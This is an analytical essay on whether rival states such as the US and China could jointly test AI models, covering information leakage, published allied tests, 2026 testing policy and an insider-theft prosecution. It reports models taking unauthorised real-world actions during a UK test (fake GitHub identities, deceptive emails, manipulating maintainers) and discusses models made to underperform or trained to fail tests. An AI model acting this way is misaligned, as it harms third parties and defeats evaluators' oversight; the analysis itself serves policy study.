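# Joint AI testing between rival states: what it would reveal beyond espionage, commercial access and open publication

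## Joint testing between rivals and the measure of marginal intelligence value

In joint AI testing, two governments, or bodies acting for them, examine the same AI model or exchange test results under an agreed procedure. Allies already do this. The United States evaluates models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and Britain through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint testing exercise by these two bodies as a standard example of governments working together on AI. As of late November 2026, the United States and China had announced no joint testing with each other.

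Rival governments have a reason to test AI models jointly: a dangerous model built in one country can do damage in the other, so each would like to know what the other's models can do. The usual counterintelligence objection is that the rival would use the tests to collect secrets. But the rival is already collecting information. It can recruit insiders, pay for access to commercial models, read published papers, and download any model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model). The objection has force only to the extent that a joint test would add to this baseline, and how much it would add depends a good deal on the kind of test.

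### Forms of joint testing

From the least exposure of the model to the most, the options run roughly as follows.

1. Exchanging test methods. Each government explains how it tests. Neither touches the other's models.
2. Exchanging results. Each government tests its own country's models and hands over the findings. The recipient gets a claim about a model and has to decide whether to believe it.
3. Query access. The tester sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, without seeing weights or code. Any customer can do the same once the model is on sale, so the gain for a government lies mostly in pre-release access, meaning permission to test before customers can.
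4. Access with safeguards removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. A tester who gets a version without these protections sees abilities that the public version hides.
5. Access to weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and keep it. No later agreement can reliably bring the copy back.
6. Visits to a developer's site. Inspectors see machines, buildings, staff and working habits.

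Visits come last because they expose things unrelated to the model under test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors who come to a data centre to check one claim may leave with details of the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. Visits could arguably swap places with sharing the weights, since a guided tour may reveal much less than a copy of the weights.

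The list ranks exchanges by how much they expose the model, and ranking them by how much they expose the tester's own knowledge would give a different order. A good test contains knowledge about the danger it looks for. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, describes how a developer could take an evaluation that measures how much a model can help with offensive cyber operations and use it to train that ability into a model. Two governments that swap detailed test methods may therefore reveal more than two that swap a page of scores, even though only the scores come from actual models.

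### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, and their governments held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, at least in setting up formal arrangements. At their Washington summit they agreed to create a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz,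 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It would cover the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Testing became part of the discussion on 10 November, in a speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had prepared for a New York audience, the National Committee on US-China Relations. In it he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes this and his explanation that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

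This is not joint testing, because two governments can trade advice on how to test without examining each other's models or learning any scores. Bessent's phrase could describe either a page of general principles about when a developer should test or a working set of test problems with instructions for running them, and the counterintelligence objection applies very differently to each.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent afterwards singled out an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is wider than the nuclear agreement of 2024 but vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*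 notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government offers to let the other test a model in any of these reported statements.

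Recent politics give little sign of such an offer soon. At the APEC summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic withheld from the public, was refused. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress on farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

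### The formula

The marginal intelligence value of a joint test is what a state knows with the test and all its other sources, minus what it would have known from the other sources alone by the same date:

V(other sources + test) − V(other sources)

V(I) is the value of a body of information I to the state that holds it. Information is valuable because it improves decisions, and the standard definition in decision theory is V(I) = E[max E(u(a) | I)], where a is an action open to the state, u(a) is how well that action turns out, E is an average weighted by probability, and the maximum runs over all available actions. For each thing the state might learn, it picks the action with the best expected outcome given what it learned, and V is how well it does on average.

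The marginal intelligence value of a joint test is the amount it adds to what a state already learns from its spies and other sources. Suppose, on an invented scale, that those sources are worth 80 to the state, and that a joint test would be worth 30 if it were the only source. If the test mostly repeats what the spies have reported, the combined total might be 82, so the test adds 2. If the test supplies the piece that lets the state use material it had already stolen, the total might be 130, so the test adds 50, more than it would have been worth alone. The figures of 80 and 30 are the same in both cases, so an official can't conclude from them that the test is harmless because spying yields more, or that the government should refuse it because it gives away 30.

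No government can put real numbers on V, but the formula is useful because anyone who uses it to argue that a test would reveal something also has to say what else would have revealed it, and by when.

Another source may already have revealed every fact in the test report, but the joint test could still have marginal intelligence value.

Timing is the most obvious reason. If a government gets query access to a rival's model six weeks before launch, the test may add a lot during those weeks. It adds little after launch, when officials could buy an account and learn most of the same things. How much the early access adds depends on whether the government can use the time, for example to fix vulnerable software or prepare its hospitals and power companies. Warning here means information that arrives early enough, and that officials trust enough, for a government to act before the rival's new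 capability is in use.

The value of a joint test depends partly on how confident a state already is in its intelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency puts a 60% probability on a report that a rival's unreleased model can find serious software flaws unaided, and the government will order emergency repairs only at 80%. A test that raises the estimate to 95% would lead the government to order the repairs, even though it adds no new allegation. If the agency had started at 90%, the same test would not have changed the decision. A rival could, however, submit a weakened version of its model or prepare the model to underperform. A state that properly allows for this possibility can discount the result and, in the simple setting of the formula, is never worse off for having more information. If the state is deceived, it can end up worse off than if it had not taken part, which gives the test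 a marginal value below zero.

A joint test can also help a state use material it already has. Testers rely on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods that bring out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues mention a famous example, in which the instruction to "think step by step" markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks. A state that learns such a technique from a joint test can apply it to its own models and any open-weight models it has downloaded. Similarly, a stolen internal document may refer to tests only by code name, and an afternoon with the people who designed those tests could let an analyst understand it. This is how a test worth 30 comes to add 50 in the invented figures above. It ought to worry a security service more than any other mechanism, because the better a rival is at spying, the more material it has that a test could make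 usable.

### Outflow and inflow

A joint test involves two states, each with its own baseline, so the formula has to be applied to each. From the American point of view, outflow is the marginal value of the test to China, and inflow is its marginal value to the United States. The counterintelligence objection is about outflow, but the United States also has to weigh inflow. A large outflow may be acceptable in return for a larger inflow, while even a small one may not be worthwhile if the United States gains nothing.

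Sharing information with a rival does not always hurt the sender. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. American officials wanted the Soviets to know this because an accidental launch would have been a catastrophe for both countries. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early devices were also simple enough for American experts to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. A finding that a certain type of model escapes its operators' control might likewise be worth sharing, but a score showing how well a model plans cyberattacks probably would not be.

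Joint testing also reveals information about the tester. If Chinese officials query an American model on American machines, the American developer can record their questions and learn from them what China worries about and how skilled its testers are. This exposure is more damaging when the subject is more serious. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluating a model for offensive cyber ability may require the parties to share sensitive information, while testing it for false or biased content would not. They also cite early demonstrations of secure environments that keep the test data private, which would reduce this leak but not the others.

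The two baselines are unlikely to match. Xi has urged other countries to use open-source AI, and once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can do nearly everything with it that a joint test would allow. When an American developer sells access to a model but keeps the weights, China can learn less about it without a joint test. This is true even allowing for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which American developers accuse Chinese firms of practising on a large scale. The two sides could therefore learn very different amounts from a seemingly equal exchange of one model each.

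### The objection and the reply

In its January 2025 commentary, which remains a careful statement of the American worry, RAND argues that safety techniques are often dual use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, can steer a model towards any values the raters hold, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. Safety research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Better safety measures may also encourage people to take more risks. American officials declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan, feeling safer, would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

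The commentary then addresses the objection that China's researchers are good and will sooner or later find most of these things themselves. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this, but argues that a lead of even months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

This exchange is a dispute about the baseline. "They will find it anyway" means that the second term of the formula will eventually match the first, and "months may matter" means that it has not done so yet. Both can be true, and together they suggest estimating the outflow as the number of months sooner the rival gets the knowledge, multiplied by what a month is worth. By this measure, RAND's argument is strong against handing over training methods or elicitation techniques, which a rival can use at once. It is much weaker against handing over a test score, from which the rival learns that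 something is possible but little about how to do it. If a few months of lead matter, so do a few months of warning about the other side's next model, and RAND's commentary does not weigh the two against each other.

RAND still favours engagement on less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model's abilities should cause alarm. It thinks the United States could learn something from China there too, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting and the United States had little experience of it. RAND's history of permissive action links gives another reason to begin early. Sharing worked with the Soviet Union, whose experts had dealt with American experts before, but the lack of such contacts hindered it with China and Pakistan.

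Bucknall and colleagues (April 2025) identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, advance the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor. They assess four areas of work against these risks and judge that evaluations and shared infrastructure are harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification research or common protocols.

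Evaluations mostly raise the last three risks. Elicitation techniques can improve a rival's models directly, and a precise measure of a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a target. Tests in sensitive fields draw on sensitive knowledge. Joint exercises may also require privileged access to the models and the systems that run the tests, and a visitor could compromise either. Verification is easier because it only checks a claim that someone has already made, such as that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset, while evaluation finds out something new. Verification therefore adds confidence but few facts, which keeps the outflow of information low.

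These judgements come from 22 researchers' reasoning about each area; the paper reports no case of a joint test between rivals leaking information. It explicitly sets aside the specific benefits of cooperating in each area. It examines what cooperation could reveal to a rival, mostly without subtracting what the rival would learn anyway. The paper adds that governments should not necessarily avoid the harder areas.

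The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, replies that cooperation does not require sharing model parameters, or weights. Procedurally, this is right. Only one of the six forms of joint testing, access to weights, requires a developer to hand them over, and a government that always refused to do so could still exchange scores or allow queries. Withholding the weights removes the fear of losing the model itself, but it does not protect elicitation techniques or test questions, which a detailed exchange of "best practices" would be quite likely to include.

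## What government testers see: British and American tests before release

Allied governments have already run tests in which the developer keeps its weights, and they have published a good deal about them. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Neither institute had much reason to hide its methods from the other, so their reports are a fair guide to what such a test reveals when the testers trust each other, though rivals would presumably show each other less.

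### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Before releasing the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave both institutes "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes do not state how long it lasted. CAISI was then called US AISI. Staff first ran a trial set of tasks and checked the results for faults in their own set-up that were holding the model back. They corrected these and then ran the full set. Anthropic heard the initial findings before the release, and the public report followed in November.

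Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other with methods and interpreting the findings. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

In many of the tests the model acted as an agent, which means it could use software tools over many steps. The testers' software sends the model a prompt with the task, the available tools and the results of every step so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action. The software carries out the action in an isolated virtual environment, then sends the model a new prompt that includes the result. This repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of turns.

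In the cyber tests, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, hidden in a target system. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 developed privately by experts in offensive security. The scores below are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

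| Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American: Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British: technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British: cybersecurity apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

US AISI tested the new Sonnet on 1,166 multiple-choice biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public set. With software tools, the model slightly outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but did much worse than them on laboratory protocols and cloning. UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

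Before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, the institutes tested an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. They did not test safeguards this time. The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the American tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The NSA is an intelligence agency, so intelligence staff saw results from a nominally civilian test. A Chinese testing team would probably report to Chinese intelligence.

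### The network's exercises

The international network of AI safety institutes began with a much safer test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the members knew that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for the members to learn much about current models from them. They went ahead to learn how to run a test together, and their experts met weekly.

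This would suit rivals as a rehearsal. Anyone can download both the model and the questions, so each side would gain almost no new intelligence, apart from what its team might notice about the other's engineering. It would at least give American and Chinese experts working contacts. According to RAND, the lack of such contacts hindered the sharing of nuclear safety devices with China.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. UK AISI also lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Two allies can test a rival's model together without asking the rival if the model's developer has published the weights.

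### Testing in 2026

CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. OpenAI describes working with CAISI and UK AISI to attack its safeguards against biological misuse, and also describes security tests of whole products rather than models alone.

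The White House then gave the NSA a larger role. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The scheme is voluntary, and under the order it cannot be read as a licensing requirement.

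Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together and who get the model before the public does. The government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before public release, although press accounts usually describe the 30 days as running up to public release. A draft in May had asked for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

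Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, The Next Web reported. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. She also reports that officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. In September the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that had sued for them.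 Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the release revealed the framework "very partly".

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even allies outside the process would have to guess how it works. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). In 2024 a Chinese analyst could read on an American government website how US AISI had tested o1, down to the number of turns it allowed. No comparable document exists for the newest models. With less published, China would learn more about American methods from the same joint test today than it would have in 2024.

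Secrecy also makes Bessent's proposed exchange of "best practices" harder to picture, because Washington seems unlikely to tell Beijing anything about testing that it has not yet told its allies.

UK AISI still publishes its results, and some of its tests reveal more than anything in the 2024 reports. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate maintainers of real software. Nolan reports that the institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but that its researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.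 If a Chinese institute had been running that test on an American model, the two governments would have had to establish quickly that the emails were an accident.

### What the tester learns

The table below lists what government testers see, based on the published tests and the 2026 accounts. The last column shows what a rival could get anyway once the model is on sale.

| What a test might expose | Do testers get it? | Can a customer get it after release? |
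|---|---|---|
| Outputs and a record of each step | Yes | Yes |
| Failures, and the help needed to get past them | Yes | Yes, with enough work |
| Scores at full strength | Yes, as a minimum | Yes, with skilled testers |
| Behaviour without safeguards | Often | Only by defeating the safeguards |
| Reasoning text | For Sonnet; unclear for o1 | If the developer shows it |
| Weights | Not through queries | Not for a closed model |
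| Training data | Only faint clues | Only faint clues |
| Chips and training methods | No | No |

Failures can be more informative than scores. When Sonnet could not solve a British task called "My Place", the testers gave it hints to see how much help it needed. It consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with further hints. A government learns from this roughly what a human attacker would have to contribute, but a customer with the same task and enough patience could learn it too.

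The tests may also not show the models at "full strength". Both reports warn that users with more time are likely to find techniques the testers missed, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

The tester might also keep the outputs for distillation, but a rival could buy far more of them through ordinary accounts. On Cybench, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at 40 tasks, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt, or at most 40,000 messages per model.

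Querying a model gives testers some clues about what its developer has kept hidden. UK AISI compared Sonnet's results on public and private tasks and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, which could mean that the training data included public tasks. It called the comparison highly uncertain. Neither report describes the testers receiving weights or learning which chips Anthropic and OpenAI used or how they trained the models.

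Of the items in the table, the main one that a test adds even after launch is how the model behaves without safeguards. Customers can try to get round a closed model's safeguards, but they may fail, and the developer may close their accounts. Testers are given a version without them. That version may produce dangerous material during the test. This hardly matters in a capture-the-flag task, because the testers planted the flaw themselves, but if they pointed the model at software that people use, the transcript could contain a working attack. Two rivals who agreed to test models without safeguards would therefore also need to agree on the targets.

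Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that the real use of the American framework is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help with both cyber offence and defence. If so, China would want pre-release access for the same purpose, and American officials who value the framework have some reason to refuse China that access.

### What the model's owner learns

The owner of a model may be better placed to spy during a test than the tester, though the counterintelligence objection usually assumes the tester is the spy. If the model runs on the owner's machines, every prompt arrives there, and in an agent test the prompt contains the task, the tools and the whole record so far. Without breaking into anything, the owner can read the test as it happens, except for the parts the tester withholds, such as the scoring rules.

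This gives the owner the testers' questions and their elicitation methods, which consist largely of what they put into the prompts and how they respond when the model gets stuck. The hints for "My Place" show how much testers can reveal this way. If a tester explains a vulnerability to find out whether the model can exploit it, the owner receives the explanation too.

The owner can infer from the choice of questions what the tester's government worries about. UK AISI's published scheme divides cyber skill into nine areas, one of them knowledge of critical national infrastructure, and seven levels, the highest being that of a well-resourced nation state. This is too general to reveal much. A private task about one model of controller in a water-treatment plant would reveal much more, because it would suggest that somebody in the tester's government thinks those controllers are exposed. Similarly,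 ten questions about one step in making a pathogen would indicate which step the government considers the real obstacle for a weapons programme. Omissions can also be revealing, but they are harder to interpret, since testers may skip a subject because it doesn't worry them or because they consider it too sensitive to mention.

If government testers use an ordinary paid account, the owner of a commercial model receives their questions even without a joint test. But the owner has to pick those questions out from all its other customers' traffic, without knowing they are there. In a joint test, the owner knows which questions come from the testers.

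A rival can learn about models from papers, open weights and commercial access, but none of these contain private test questions. UK AISI said it keeps tasks private because they can represent specific, plausible ways to misuse a model, and because private tasks are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. Published tasks could end up in training data, so a testing body has a lasting reason to withhold them, apart from secrecy about threats. The American government classifies its cyber benchmarks. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), a newer programme, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, will also grade models on exclusive data. Of the four baseline sources, only theft could supply such questions. Unless the rival already has a source inside the testing body, nearly all the value of leaked questions is additional to what it already has.

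It can also make later tests unreliable. An owner that has seen the questions can train its next model to do well on them, or to fail them so that the model looks harmless, and the tester may not be able to tell.

In an American-Chinese test, which side is exposed to this leak depends on whose machines run the model. American testers can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines, so China sees none of their prompts. The United States therefore risks revealing its test questions mainly when it queries unreleased or closed Chinese models on Chinese servers. Those are also the models it can learn least about by other means.

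Moving the model to the tester's machines would stop the leak. The US government can ask American companies for this because it has classified facilities and can hold them to an agreement. Between rivals, the same arrangement would protect the tester but give its government a copy of the weights, which query access keeps with the owner. Handing over the weights would be a much larger exposure than the leak it prevents.

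### Ways to limit the leak

Using only public tasks is the simplest remedy, and the Sonnet tests suggest that testers lose less by doing so than one might expect. US AISI relied on public task sets for biology, cyber and AI development. UK AISI used both public and private cyber tasks, and took the comparison between them as some evidence that contamination did not explain its broad conclusions. But those models were weak by current standards, and public tasks become less useful over time, as two of the network's three benchmarks already had in 2024. A dishonest owner can also prepare for public tasks in advance. The prompts and tools that testers add to a public task can still reveal their methods. US AISI rewrote instructions and fixed bugs in the sets it borrowed, so a rival watching the test would have seen changes that were not in the public versions.

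Each side can run its own tests in two ways. If both test the same model separately, as the American and British institutes did, they can hide their tasks from each other, but the company that hosts the model still sees both sets. If each government tests only its own country's models and shares the results, neither has to reveal its tasks. The recipient then has to trust the reported score, and the 2024 results show how hard a score can be to interpret. o1 was ten percentage points ahead of the best comparison model on the American cyber tasks and eleven points behind on the easier British ones. The tasks differed, the samples were small, and o1's trouble with tools may have affected the two set-ups differently. Explaining the difference in results requires the tasks and transcripts, which allies can show each other but rivals would want to keep secret.

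Reporting results only as pass or fail mostly protects the model's owner, by hiding how the model fails and by how much. It doesn't keep the test questions secret if they have already passed through the owner's servers. It also magnifies small differences. On UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks, the new version of Sonnet scored 36% and the old version 29%, which correspond to five tasks solved and four. A pass mark between those scores would have passed one model and failed the other because of a single task.

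A secret threshold might not stay secret either. An owner with several versions of a model, whose relative strength it already knows, could estimate the threshold by always submitting the version in the middle of the remaining range. Each verdict would halve that range, so ten would in principle narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Real scores are too noisy for that precision, but a government that classifies its thresholds would still have good reason to limit the number of submissions.

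Technical methods may eventually do better than any of these rules. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). For a joint test, the aim would be to prevent the owner from reading the questions and the tester from copying the model. Both governments would have to trust the hardware and software that enforce this, and neither would readily accept equipment supplied by the other.

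For now, the most practical compromise is probably to use public tasks in the joint test and save the private ones until the model is on sale, when a government can run them through an ordinary account. But the government would then learn nothing from its best tasks in the weeks before launch, when the joint test is the only way to run them.

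## Insider theft: the Google TPU prosecution

Theft is the only one of a rival's other sources that reaches what a company keeps entirely to itself, whether test questions or chip designs. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied Google's files on its AI data centres and then tried to start a company in China, produced a detailed public record of one such theft. Supporters of joint testing could conveniently conclude from it that China steals American AI secrets anyway, so a joint test would do the United States little harm.

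### How Ding took the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, particularly to help graphics processing units (GPUs), a common type of AI chip, work efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them, according to prosecutors in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

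He copied files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Google logged transfers out of its network and had a system to catch leaks, so he copied the contents of files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages, which seems to cover only the documents that contained trade secrets.

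About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young AI software company in Beijing, emailed Ding several times about a job as chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software to manage large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

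That November, Ding pitched Zhisuan on stage in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). A MiraclePlus affiliate had just agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company. A few days later he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the Chinese government's schemes for attracting people who have done research abroad.

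Google first caught Ding that same month, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention about a thousand files he had taken earlier, and Google apparently did not look for them. The company learned of the Beijing pitch, searched his network history and found the rest only on 29 December, three days after he resigned. The earliest upload was then nineteen months old. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China.

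Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on the 6th.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

The government charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and later expanded the case to fourteen counts. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty on all of them after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, one of each for every category of stolen material. For theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that Google would suffer. For economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

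Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that nobody had shown the documents were used commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Before the trial, they had also argued that the espionage law could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in June 2025 because the law does not require government sponsorship or coordination. But he called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

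In June 2026 Chhabria refused Ding a new trial and left the theft convictions in place, but on 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did so because most of the evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind came from the autumn and winter of 2023, months after the uploads had ended that spring. That evidence included a presentation that cited state AI policy, the talent application, and a memo about selling to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, and that downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria pointed out that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

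On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution for its losses. The sentencing guidelines had suggested zero to six months, and his lawyers had asked for three months at home. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

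No espionage conviction now supports the claim that Ding stole on behalf of the Chinese government. Early commentary treated the verdict as proof of Chinese state theft, and FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a policy brief written days after the trial, described Ding as stealing on the government's behalf. Even the original verdict would not have established this, since a thief can intend to benefit a government that does not know about him. The acquittal concerns Ding's intent, so it leaves open whether any of the files reached Chinese officials.

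### What the files describe

Google trains and runs its models on thousands of connected chips. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and also buys GPUs from another company and builds its own machines around those GPUs. The seven categories of trade secrets cover nearly every layer of such a system. The last column below is an estimate of how useful each category would be to a rival with good engineers, which the trial did not try to measure.

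| Layer | What the files describe | What a competent rival could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| TPU chip | Instructions and internal specifications for its processing cores, memory access and links to other chips | Improve its own chip designs and avoid some dead ends |
| TPU and GPU machines | Design, performance and operation of whole machines and systems | Plan its own data centres with fewer costly mistakes |
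| Control software | How programs manage the chips, pass data between them and divide up work | Get more training out of the chips it already has |
| Network card | A custom component, and its software, for moving data quickly across large networks | Reduce the time that chips spend waiting for data |

The software and networking files are probably the most useful to a Chinese developer. When thousands of chips train a model together, each does part of the calculation, and they have to exchange results before continuing. If some chips finish late, others sit idle. If better coordination raised the share of time a developer's chips do useful work from 30% to 40%, the same chips would do a third more training. That matters a lot to a company that cannot buy as many advanced chips as it wants.

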